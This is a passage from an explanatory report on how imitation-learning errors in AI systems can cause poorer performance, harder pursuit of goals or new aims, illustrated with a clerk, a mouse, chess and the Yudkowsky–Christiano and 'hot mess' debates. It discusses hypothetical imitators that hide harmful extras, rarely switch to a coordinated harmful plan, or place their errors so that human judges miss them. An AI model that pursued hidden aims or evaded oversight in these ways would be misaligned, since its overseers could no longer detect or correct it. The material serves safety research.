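# Kinds of imitation error and which of them introduce goal-directed behaviour

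## What imitation error and goal-directed behaviour mean

Imitation learning methods train a computer system to act as people do. Developers collect records of what people did in many situations and adjust the system until it produces similar actions in similar situations. Engineers have used these methods to teach cars to steer and robot arms to handle objects. The largest application by far is the language model, which learns from human writing to continue a text roughly as its author might have.

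Imitation also appeals to people who worry that very capable AI systems may pursue a goal harder than anyone intended, or pursue one that nobody gave them. A system that does only what a person would do in its place seems to avoid this problem, since human behaviour, whatever its faults, is familiar. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* proposes a system that copies a person and asks that person for help whenever plausible models of the person make different predictions. Paul Christiano has proposed building powerful assistants out of many imitated humans working together, and he and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this plan in 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*.

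However, no copy is exact, so a proposal that relies on imitating people inherits the copy's errors. Some errors would only make the system clumsy. Others might make it pursue a goal aggressively, which imitation was supposed to prevent. It is hard to tell the two kinds apart.

### Copying as prediction

The demonstrator is the person whose recorded behaviour supplies the training data, and the imitator is the system that learns from it. Mathematically, each is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in every situation. The situation can include everything that has happened up to then. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next word or fragment of a word. Imitation error is any difference between the imitator's probabilities and the demonstrator's.

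Take an office clerk whose client has not paid an invoice. Over many such cases the clerk sends a written reminder 60% of the time, telephones 30% of the time, and waits another week in the remaining 10%. The simplest way to train an imitator of this clerk is behaviour cloning. The training program goes through the records one at a time, looks up the probability that the imitator gave to the action the clerk actually took, and charges a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that probability. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. The program then nudges the imitator's internal settings in whatever direction lowers the penalty. The average penalty is the cross-entropy. With p for the clerk's probabilities and q for the imitator's, it is

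H(p, q) = −Σ p(a) log q(a)

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. Suppose that the imitator has arrived at 50% for writing, 30% for telephoning and 20% for waiting. With natural logarithms, which give an answer in units called nats, the cross-entropy is 0.6 × 0.693 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.1 × 1.609, or about 0.938 nats. A perfect copy would not score zero. The clerk's own choices vary from case to case, so even an imitator with exactly the clerk's probabilities would pay about 0.898 nats. The excess over that floor, 0.040 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

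KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)] = H(p, q) − H(p, p)

The KL divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Training cannot change how variable the clerk is, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

The order of p and q matters. The formula averages over what the clerk does, so the divergence is infinite if the imitator never waits but the clerk sometimes does. The divergence can still be small if the imitator occasionally does something no clerk ever does. For example, an imitator that matches the clerk perfectly in 99 cases out of 100 and empties the client's bank account in the other has a divergence of about 0.010 nats, a quarter of the figure for the harmless imitator that waits a little too often. Swapping p and q, so that the formula averages over what the imitator does, would make this imitator's divergence infinite, but behaviour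 cloning does not minimise that quantity.

Neither formula has a term for what happens after the action. The penalty depends only on the match with the clerk's record, not on whether the client pays. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards a system for results. Imitation looks safe largely because its training ignores them. If an imitator trained purely by cloning has goals, they must come from the demonstrators or from whatever mechanisms developed inside the imitator as it learned to match them.

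### Goal-directedness seen from outside

Researchers disagree about what it takes for a system to have a goal. In one tradition, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, only behaviour matters, and an observer may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure based on this idea, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

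The calculation begins with a guess at what the system is after, in the form of a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. It then needs a prediction of how something that seeks U would behave. Real seekers differ in skill, so MacDermott and colleagues use a whole range of predictions, from random behaviour to flawless behaviour, and at each level of success they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. That way the prediction contains no assumption beyond the aim itself. For a single choice the predictions have the form

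πᵦ(a | s) = exp(β·U(a, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′, s))

Here U(a, s) is the expected utility of action a in situation s, the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the system, and β is a dial for rationality: at zero every action is equally likely, and as β grows the best action takes all the probability. The score is the success of the best-fitting prediction, less the success of pure chance:

MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log πᵦ(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

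E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, the sum is over its decisions, and n is the number of options at each decision.

Their running example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal chance, and moves one way or the other. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. (A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure registers any reliable relation to the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could attach a minus sign in such cases.)

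If the observer has no particular aim in mind, the same method can search a class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. This version is needed to look for an aim that the demonstrators lacked. In a small simulated world with a cliff and a target, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four. The score for the official goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying. The score from the open search stayed high, because the simulated agent always went to the nearest target squares and so behaved as if it were seeking those squares in particular. The search had found a narrower goal than the designers specified, though in this case that goal was only a by-product of taking the shortest route.

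The measure depends heavily on which outcomes the observer chooses to look at. Any system that behaves in a fixed way is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if "doing exactly that" counts as a goal, so MacDermott and colleagues think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would be uninformative. The observer will also miss any goal that concerns an outcome they did not measure. The score reflects only the situations a system actually gets into, so two almost identical systems that differ in their first move may spend the rest of their time in different situations and receive scores arbitrarily far apart. A large gap between an imitator's score and its demonstrator's therefore does not necessarily mean that the imitation error is large.

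MEG also leaves skill and effort tangled together. A system may reach an outcome rarely because it has little inclination towards it or because it is bad at getting there. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to pull the two apart by defining goal-directedness as the share of its own ability that a system puts to use:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

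The goal-directedness score measures how much of its ability a model uses on a task. If random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and the model builds 16.5 cm, the score is 0.75. To estimate full ability, the researchers first tested each model on the parts of a task separately. In one task, the models had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks of unknown height. They could measure the blocks as often as they liked, but each measurement had random error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably take more measurements, and continued without them. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. Their ranking by goal-directedness stayed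 roughly the same across tasks and did not match their ranking by task performance.

These commercial assistants had been trained further after learning to predict text, so the results do not measure how goal-directed a pure imitator is. Everitt and colleagues' ratio can show that an imitator uses its abilities more fully than a person does in pursuing the goal stated in the prompt, but it cannot detect other goals. They acknowledge that a model may have other goals from its training, such as keeping answers short, which compete with the stated one.

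### A planner on the inside

The other account defines goal-directedness by mechanism, so a system is goal-directed if it contains a planner, an internal process that compares possible actions by their predicted consequences and picks the best. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for this idea in AI safety. Training is an optimisation process, since it searches for settings that lower the loss. The trained system may or may not be an optimiser too. When it is, Hubinger and colleagues call this mesa-optimisation.

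*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to examine a system's internals as well as its behaviour. A system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. And a system with an unwanted goal may behave well while doing so serves that goal, in which case its good behaviour would not show whether it has the goal.

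Arghal and colleagues combine the two accounts in their experiment. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, walk through small mazes towards a goal square, with the whole maze visible to it as text. Judging by its moves, the model seemed fairly good at seeking the goal. It did worse in larger and more cluttered mazes, while rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door stood in the way, it fetched the key every time. But when they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. This could be a weak aim of collecting keys or a habit picked up from the many texts in which a key is worth having, and the moves alone are not enough to tell which.

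Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a given fact from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as sequences of several planned moves. The model's actions broadly fitted this internal picture, even where the picture was inaccurate. This is better evidence of planning than the moves alone. However, a probe can show that a network contains information about a route without showing that the network arrived at the route by comparing where different routes lead, which is what makes something a planner.

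This report mainly uses a behavioural account of goal-directed behaviour. Behaviour is goal-directed in this sense if an observer can predict it better by supposing that the system seeks some outcome, and if it adjusts when something blocks the usual route to that outcome. The internal account is useful for asking whether the adjustment will carry over to untested situations.

### What an error can add

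People are goal-directed. The clerk wants the invoice paid, and telephones when letters fail. On the behavioural account, a perfect imitator of the clerk is exactly as goal-directed as the clerk. On the internal account this is less certain, though it is hard to see how a system could match a planning person in situations new to both without doing something like planning. Goal-directed behaviour in an imitator is therefore not in itself a sign of error, and the important question is how an error changes the goal-directedness the imitator would have had without it.

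As far as its training loss is concerned, an imitator that becomes more capable should only become more like the person it imitates, including their laziness and scruples. This is somewhat reassuring, since a person who becomes more capable gets better at reaching their own ends. An error matters for safety when it breaks this link between greater ability and closer imitation.

Imitation error can cause worse performance, where the imitator reaches the demonstrators' ends less often than they did. It can cause harder pursuit, where the imitator seeks an end the demonstrators already had, but more consistently or effectively than they did. Or it can introduce a new aim, an outcome that the imitator's behaviour seeks and the demonstrators' behaviour did not. To illustrate the differences, we can take the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time as the demonstrator and apply MacDermott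 and colleagues' formula to three faulty copies of it, first for the aim of getting cheese and then for the aim of being on the left.

| | Moves towards cheese | Score for seeking cheese (nats) | Score for seeking the left side (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 80% | 0.19 | 0 |
| Copy with worse performance | 60% | 0.02 | 0 |
| Copy with harder pursuit | 95% | 0.49 | 0 |
| Copy that always goes left | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

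The high score in the bottom row may not indicate an aim. After a single move, "being on the left" and "moving left" are the same thing, so any fixed behaviour would score high. The copy might have acquired an aim, or its steering might be stuck. An experimenter could find out by putting a wall in the way. A mouse with stuck steering would push against the wall, while a mouse with the aim of reaching the left side would look for a way round. Many errors in real systems look like the bottom row at first, and experiments often don't include a test like the wall.

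Harder pursuit of one aim can damage others. A copy of a mouse that gets the cheese more reliably than the original is probably an improvement, but people hold many aims at once and pursue most of them half-heartedly, which often protects their other aims. For example, the clerk wants the money but will not ring the client at midnight. A copy that pursued payment twice as consistently, with everything else unchanged, might well make that call.

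Strangeness and goal-directedness are separate properties, so the errors that make an imitator strange are not necessarily the ones that make it dangerous. An action is strange, or alien, if no person would take it in that situation, and this is measured by how improbable the action is under the demonstrators' distribution. Goal-directedness depends on how the system's actions relate to outcomes. Human behaviour can be aimless, like a slip of the tongue, or goal-directed, like a colleague's efforts to get promoted. A chess engine is alien and, within its game, entirely goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues describe behaviour that is alien and aimless, in which some of the weaker models got caught in a loop and repeated the same measurement over and over. No person would do this, and the repetition serves no goal. Such a model looks diligent if one only counts its measurements, but Everitt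 and colleagues warn that the count does not distinguish habit from deliberation.

### Optimisers upstream and downstream of the imitation

If an imitator does contain a planner, that planner can serve different purposes. A comment beneath Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky, separates two extreme cases. An optimiser is *downstream* of the imitation when it exists because the system copies people and people optimise. For example, an imitated clerk works out how to get an invoice paid because the real clerk would. An optimiser is *upstream* when its optimising produces the imitation. It aims to predict accurately and outputs the clerk's likely action as a means to that end, so it need not share the clerk's goal of getting the invoice paid.

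A participant in the same discussion objected, in effect, that the distinction is needlessly confusing, since a copy of an optimiser is an optimiser either way. But the two cases differ in whose aims the system has. A downstream planner has the demonstrator's aims, or a distorted version of them. David Krueger's argument that imitation may be unsafe concerns such a distortion, in which the system models people as planners and gets the goal or the strength of the planning slightly wrong. An upstream optimiser aims at accurate prediction or some stand-in for it, which no clerk does, so it meets the definition of a new aim even while its output is faultless. The two could be impossible to tell apart on the training records, since both would give the clerk's probabilities and reach the same cross-entropy.

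According to the comment, most real systems would be messier than either extreme, but the language models of its day belong on the downstream side. The reason given is that it is much easier to get optimisation out of them by having them imitate human problem-solving than by contriving a text whose continuation they could predict only by solving a hard problem. That is a reasonable inference about how those models worked in 2022, but it leaves open when, if ever, further training would move a system to the upstream side.

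## Random noise and why the amount of error is a poor guide

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether to trust an imitator more the closer it is to the person it copies. Yudkowsky granted that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. He asked how fast that assurance fades as the copy becomes less exact, and he thought the answer depended on in what sense the copy was close.

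### X and only X

The danger he had in mind arises when developers can test for what they want but not for what they don't want. Suppose they want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can train a system to write better and better solvers by running each candidate program, checking the cube and counting the moves. But a solver might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile phone signals. It would still pass, because the tests only cover how it solves the cube. Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem. Testing for X, the property the developers want, is easy, but testing for "X and only X" would require a check for every possible hidden extra, including those that nobody has thought of.

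Christiano accepted the problem but described its source differently. Reinforcement learning rewards only X, so the reward does not favour phone signals. However, a search for systems that are good at X can find one that seeks Y, and its actions then serve both X and Y. On his account, the worrying extras come from an optimiser that training produced by accident.

Exact imitation would avoid the problem. If Christiano would not hide a transmitter in a cube solver, an exact copy of him would not either, and nobody would need to test for one. Yudkowsky found this the most interesting idea in Christiano's plan. He then asked how much of this protection would remain if the imitation were inexact in different ways.

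A copy might count as near because its outputs differ from the person's by only a small numerical distance. Yudkowsky expected the protection to disappear very quickly in this case if something intelligent was choosing the differences, since limiting the size of a change doesn't limit its effects. For example, changing two digits of the bank account number in a payment letter leaves the text almost identical but sends the money to someone else.

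"Near" might instead mean that a human judge cannot tell the copy from a human. Yudkowsky thought this gave no protection against any Y that people cannot detect. In the phone example, the judge would have to notice the signals, which no human would do.

The third possibility was an agent that "behaves exactly like Paul Christiano but 5 IQ points dumber". Yudkowsky thought this copy would be fairly safe, provided we knew for sure that the lost IQ points were the only difference. It would write slightly worse cube solvers. It would have no more reason than Christiano to hide a transmitter in one, and would be slightly less able to do so.

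The "5 IQ points" description limits what causes the errors, while the other two limit only how large or how visible they are. No standard training method limits the causes of errors in this way. Behaviour cloning lowers the KL divergence between the copy's output probabilities and the person's. Of the three descriptions, this is closest to a small numerical distance, which Yudkowsky expected to give little protection against intelligently chosen errors.

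### Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky also did not think developers could escape the problem by making the copy exact, because imitating someone perfectly is harder than outdoing them. Building a Go program whose games a scholar could not distinguish from those of Shusaku, a great nineteenth-century Japanese player, is harder than building one that beats him. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. So a system that could copy people perfectly would probably be more capable than any person, and its developers would have to trust it before they had the safe copies that were supposed to make such systems trustworthy. A weaker system would make an inexact copy, and developers would again have to ask what kind of errors it contained.

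Christiano agreed with nearly all of this. He said that perfect imitation was implausible and that his approach did not depend on it. He hoped to rely on two kinds of check. In the first, which he called informed oversight, a smarter overseer with access to the copy's internal workings would look for actions chosen for their harmful effects. The second would search for situations in which the copy was especially likely to behave badly, or for proof that it would not. He thought that with both checks, developers could keep training imperfect copies that did no "problematic optimization". Such copies would "mess up all over the place" and might be too incompetent to be much use, but their incompetence would not make them dangerous. He called both checks hard problems and wrote that he would be largely convinced he was doomed if either proved impossible.

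The two men agreed that the amount of error was the wrong thing to look at, but disagreed about whether anyone could establish that a copy's errors were of the harmless kind. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, wrote that inexact imitation was one of the two problems that worried him most. He was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers had strong tools for reading a network's internals, but much less optimistic if they also needed other techniques.

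A commenter objected that there is always pressure towards misalignment, since even ordinary employees have interests that differ from their employers'. Christiano replied that he aimed to remove this pressure but did not claim to have done so, and that human employees bring an evolutionary history of self-interest with them. He also listed ways the pressure could return. The imitated people might optimise deliberately in order to stay competitive. Ideas that spread easily might spread among the copies whether or not they were good. The people themselves might also sometimes show harmful goal-seeking, which a faithful copy would reproduce.

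### The same error rate, arranged differently

An imitator could make frequent errors and be harmless, while another with the same error rate could be dangerous. Suppose a person works through tasks of 1,000 steps and always does the same thing in the same situation, so any difference from what the person would do counts as an error. Two imitators each make errors at 1% of steps on average.

The *scattered* imitator decides afresh at every step. With probability 0.01 it departs, and it then picks one of 10 wrong alternatives at random. Any particular wrong action at a particular step therefore has a probability of one in a thousand. If some harmful plan needs 20 particular wrong actions at 20 particular steps, the scattered imitator will carry it out with probability

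(0.01 × 0.1)²⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰

For practical purposes, this never happens. Even if the 20 actions can occur at any steps, as long as they are in the right order, the probability is still about 10⁻¹⁹.

The *switching* imitator behaves exactly like the person in 99% of episodes. In the remaining 1% it follows a different plan from beginning to end. If that plan is the harmful one, the imitator has a 0.01 probability of carrying it out in any given episode.

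| | Scattered imitator | Switching imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that depart from the person | 1% | 1% |
| Episodes without any departure | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of carrying out the 20-step plan in a given episode | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 1% |
| KL divergence from the person, per episode (nats) | 10.05 | 0.01 |

Anyone who watched a few episodes would prefer the switching imitator, which usually makes no mistakes at all. Even after 100 episodes there is a 37% chance that the other plan has not appeared once. (Yudkowsky thought that exposing a copy that placed its errors deliberately could take millions of human samples, which Christiano disputed.)

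The switching imitator also does better under behaviour cloning, with a total penalty a thousand times smaller. The scattered imitator gives the person's action a probability of 0.99 at each of the 1,000 steps, so it incurs a small penalty every time. The switching imitator incurs that penalty only at the first step. After that, the record shows that the episode is normal, and the imitator predicts the rest perfectly. Training that lowers the average penalty would therefore remove scattered errors long before it removed a rare alternative plan.

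Scattered errors can still do harm. If a single wrong action is disastrous at any point in the task, the scattered imitator will take it in about 63% of episodes. It will produce a given sequence of two wrong actions in about 26% of episodes and a given sequence of five in about 0.4%. The chance that random noise causes damage falls steeply as the damage requires more coordinated steps, and pursuing a goal against obstacles usually requires many. Random noise also lowers MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score. If the mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time chose at random on a tenth of its moves, its score would fall from 0.19 to 0.15 nats.

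Departures become correlated when something carries over from one step to the next. In a language model, each word produced becomes part of the input for the following words, so one unlikely word can alter everything after it, and small errors can accumulate. Another cause is a mixed population of demonstrators. If one writer in a hundred is a swindler, a model that imitates the whole group without error will write like a swindler from start to finish in about 1% of episodes.

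Correlated errors make a plan possible but don't guarantee one. In its odd episodes, the switching imitator might transfer money abroad or recite the alphabet for 1,000 steps. These two cases would have the same entries in every row of the table except the one about the harmful plan.

### Bias and variance

Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They run a system many times on the same task and take the average result. The bias is the distance from that average to the target. The variance is the average squared distance from the individual results to their own average. If squared distance also measures the error, then

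error = bias² + variance

The simplest case is a software test that a program either passes, which counts as 1, or fails, which counts as 0. If an AI system writes the program many times and a fraction f of its attempts fail, then the average result is 1 − f, the target is 1, and the equation becomes

f = f² + f(1 − f)

Variance therefore makes up a share 1 − f of the error. The error is all bias for a system that fails every time, half bias and half variance for one that fails half the time, and 99% variance for one that fails once in 100 attempts.

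Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this method in *The Hot Mess of AI* to ask how very capable AI systems will fail. They reasoned that a system pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a "hot mess" should go wrong differently each time. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance, which ranges from 0 when all the errors are consistent to 1 when none are. They first called this share "incoherence" and renamed it "error-incoherence" after criticism.

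The main measure of bias and variance for multiple-choice questions was based on KL divergence. The bias is the divergence between the right answer and the model's average answer, and the variance is the average divergence between that average and the model's individual answers. Measures based on squared distance gave similar results.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. They answered hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about their own attitudes, such as their attitude to being disconnected. They also fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench), and automatic tests checked the fixes. Each model generally made at least 30 attempts at each task.

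### Longer tasks and larger models

On every task, the errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each question at their median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. The same was true of software repairs with more actions.

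A commenter on the work called this trivial, because harder tasks naturally lead to more mistakes. The arithmetic of pass-or-fail tests counts against that, because variance makes up a *smaller* share of the error when the system fails more often. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* makes a better objection. For many questions, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly end in more distinct answers than a short one. The pattern might then come from the questions and reveal little about the models. The comparison within each question does not rule this out.

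When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore reduces random noise when someone can collect many answers before acting on any of them. They point out that this is often impractical for systems that act in the world, because actions such as making a payment or deleting a file can't be undone and averaged with others.

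The results for model size are much less clear. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on all kinds of question. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy. Their abstract emphasised that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM replied that the results were mixed at best and leaned towards larger models being less incoherent. In the Gemma 3 family, incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship as inconsistent, which seems right.

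In the experiment closest to pure imitation, the demonstrator was a simple optimiser, a program that moves in small steps of fixed length to the lowest point of a mathematical function. Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 of its runs and trained small networks in the style of language models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict its next step from its current position. Then they let each network run on its own for 2,048 steps and looked at where it ended up. As the networks got larger, the bias fell much faster than the variance. They concluded that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

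If that held generally, it would be good news about imitation, because imperfect copies of a goal-seeker would tend to pursue the original goal less effectively rather than pursue a different one with determination. But the networks saw only one valley with one lowest point, so they had little opportunity to acquire another aim. RobertM objects that the smaller networks' bias shows a lack of ability, not a wrong inclination. The details support him, because the small networks lost the path and stalled. In the terms used here, they performed worse but were not seeking the spots where they stalled. The variance was not random noise either. The networks always chose their most probable output, so the scatter in their end points came from their different starting points.

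### What consistency between attempts leaves out

Hägele and colleagues measured whether separate attempts at a task go wrong in the same way, not whether the errors within one attempt fit together. One of the researchers acknowledged this in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured.

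The omission matters for goal-directed behaviour because the measure does not distinguish an imitator that makes random mistakes from one that occasionally carries out a 1,000-step plan. At any given step, both the scattered and the switching imitator depart from the person in 1% of episodes. If we score each step as a match or a departure, variance makes up 99% of the error for both. The finding that longer tasks lead to less consistent errors is therefore compatible with either kind of imitator.

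RobertM made a related point about a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its errors are almost entirely inconsistent, but he asked why that should reassure him that it would not pursue goals contrary to his interests. One of the researchers answered that this would still be a much better position, because any unwanted goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. The point about copies is fair. If a plan needs ten copies of the switching imitator to cooperate, and they switch independently, the probability that all ten switch together is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Inconsistency between attempts therefore protects against conspiracies among many copies, but not against a plan that one copy can complete alone. The measure also doesn't capture whether a goal changes over time within a single attempt.

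David Johnston, who defended the paper in part, argued that a system with strong general abilities and a wrong objective would usually know the best action for that objective and take it every time. He thought a system that drew a new objective at random for each attempt would be unstable, since it might lose track of the last one and draw again, and would end up flailing. If so, high variance is some evidence that a system is not competently pursuing a wrong goal. Johnston was unsure how strong this evidence was, and said the paper could fairly be summarised as "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. Another commenter pointed out an exception to the argument, which is that the best strategy in many games is to randomise. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors varies its moves from game to game while still trying not to lose.

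Nor does a consistent error show that a model is pursuing a goal. RobertM gave the example of a broken model that gives the same answer to every question. It would score 0, the value Hägele and colleagues associate with systematic misalignment, and one of them accepted this. Similarly, a model that misreads a certain kind of diagram will choose the same wrong answer each time without pursuing any goal. To distinguish these cases from goal pursuit, an experimenter would need a test like putting a wall in front of the mouse that always goes left. Hägele and colleagues did not set out to run one. In every experiment except the one with the imitated optimiser, they also measured error against the correct or desired answer rather than what a person would have said, so a model that faithfully copied a common human misconception would show a strong bias but no imitation error.

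*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes experiments that would vary the situation in roughly this way. A system that takes a harmful action may have forgotten something it read much earlier, failed to look for information it could easily have found, or weighed everything correctly by its own standards and made a bad choice. An experimenter could repeat the forgotten information just before the decision, or explicitly offer the system a chance to ask for more. If either change prevented the harmful action, the cause was probably a lapse. The post predicts that memory lapses account for most of the inconsistency in long tasks, but reports no such tests. Any failures that remained after both changes would still need sorting, since a system can persist in an error because it is unable to do better, as well as because it has a goal.

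## Removing the noise in human choices

Scattered errors usually make an imitator worse. But people make scattered errors too, and an imitator may fail to copy them. This failure counts as imitation error because the imitator's probabilities no longer match the people's, but it makes the imitator better at what the people were trying to do.

### Temperature

The simplest way to lose human mistakes is a setting called temperature, which someone chooses when they use a trained imitator. The imitator has a probability p(a) for each action a. At temperature T, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

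q(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(a′)^(1/T)

At T = 1, the imitator's action probabilities are unchanged. Lowering T below 1 shifts probability from less likely actions to more likely ones, and as T approaches zero, the probability that the imitator takes the most likely action approaches 1.

Suppose people in a chess position play the best move 40% of the time and each of three blunders 20% of the time. An exact imitator would blunder 60% of the time. At temperature T = 0.5, the probability of the best move rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or 57%, and at T = 0.1 it rises to 99.7%. Lowering the temperature makes the imitator play better without teaching it anything new about chess, because people choose the best move more often than any one blunder.

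The gain compounds over many steps. If a game depends on 20 such positions and the players' choices are independent, they will get all 20 right about once in 91 million games. The copy at T = 0.1 will get all 20 right in 94% of games. Random noise makes long plans very unlikely to succeed, and a low temperature removes this obstacle for any plan in which each step is the most common choice.

Lowering the temperature amplifies the most common choice, whether or not it is a good one. If half of the players make the same blunder, 30% find the best move and 20% play something else, the blunder's share rises to 66% at T = 0.5 and to 99.4% at T = 0.1.

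This is a large error by the measure used in training. In the first position, the copy at T = 0.1 has a KL divergence from the players of 2.83 nats per move, about 70 times that of the imitation clerk who waited too often. Yet none of its usual moves would look strange, since each is the one that people play most. Factors other than temperature can also make an imitator less erratic than people. Reward training can reduce its variety, and a model may expect people to be more rational than they are.

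### Beating the best demonstrator

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists noise removal first among five ways an imitator could outdo people. When several people estimate a quantity, the squared error of their average estimate is never larger than the average of their squared errors, so an imitator that gives the average answer will usually beat a typical person. Cunningham thought that removing noise and combining expertise could also produce an imitator better than the best individual. Beating whoever is best at each question would require more than these two methods. He found little evidence of superhuman performance at the time.

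Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the effect a formal definition and demonstrated it with networks that learned chess from human games. In their terms, a model transcends its experts if it earns a higher average reward than the best of them:

R(model) > max over i of R(expert i)

Here the reward R measures success at what the experts were trying to do, such as winning a game. The model's training does not use this reward.

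An exact copy of the experts cannot outperform the best of them if, as Zhang and colleagues assume, each expert is equally likely to supply the answer in any situation. With unlimited data, a model learns the average of the experts' probabilities for each answer, so its expected reward is the average of theirs. If one player finds the best move 50% of the time and another 60%, their exact copy finds it 55% of the time.

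A low temperature avoids this by turning the average into a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model transcends at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if, always choosing the most probable action beats the best expert. A single expert who plays perfectly except for occasional random moves meets this condition, because the random moves are spread over all the options and the best move remains the most likely.

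A group of specialists can also meet it, if each plays perfectly in one part of the game and guesses elsewhere, and the test covers more than one specialty. With ten specialists and 30 legal moves, the nine who are guessing give each move 3% of the probability, and the tenth adds 10 percentage points to the best move. The best move therefore has a probability of 13%, and each of the others has 3%.

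(The proofs use a different formula for temperature, with exp(p/T) in place of p^(1/T). Under that formula, a temperature of 1 does not give back the original probabilities. Both formulas put all the probability on the most likely action as T approaches zero, and the proofs rely only on that limit.)

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with games from Lichess, a free online chess platform. They trained three networks, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of recorded games one character at a time. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500 (stronger players have higher ratings). The networks received neither the rules nor a view of the board. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong conventional chess program, at three of its playing levels.

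At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The third network did no better than its best demonstrators. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reported that the average Lichess rating was 1525 and that 5% of players were rated below 1000. On that scale, the first network learned from some of the weakest players on the site and played at about the average level.

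To find where the gain came from, Zhang and colleagues took positions from the first network's games and compared its moves at temperature 0.001 with its moves at temperature 1. The lower temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably well until it makes one serious blunder. Even at the lower temperature, the network chose Stockfish's preferred move only about 30% of the time, so it was still far from expert play.

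They attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that players had faced more than 100 times, choices varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. They suggest that a 1000-rated player might be roughly a 1500-rated player with added noise, while a 1500-rated player is not just a noisy 2000-rated player. This is plausible, but three networks are not many to test it on. The two successful networks also stopped at about 1500, the level the third failed to pass, so that may be close to the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position.

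Zhang and colleagues stress that their results show "just denoising of errors". They do not claim that the networks can find solutions a human expert could not devise.

### Shared mistakes and divided knowledge

A vote removes errors only if the voters make different ones. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined this condition in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts that no model could already know. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and got others wrong, and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on their paragraphs. In one experiment, 100 experts each knew a fifth of the facts and made independent mistakes. The model got over 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer, but was only about as accurate as a single expert when sampled at temperature 1.

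People who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, so the majority can be wrong. Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways an imitator can still outperform its sources.

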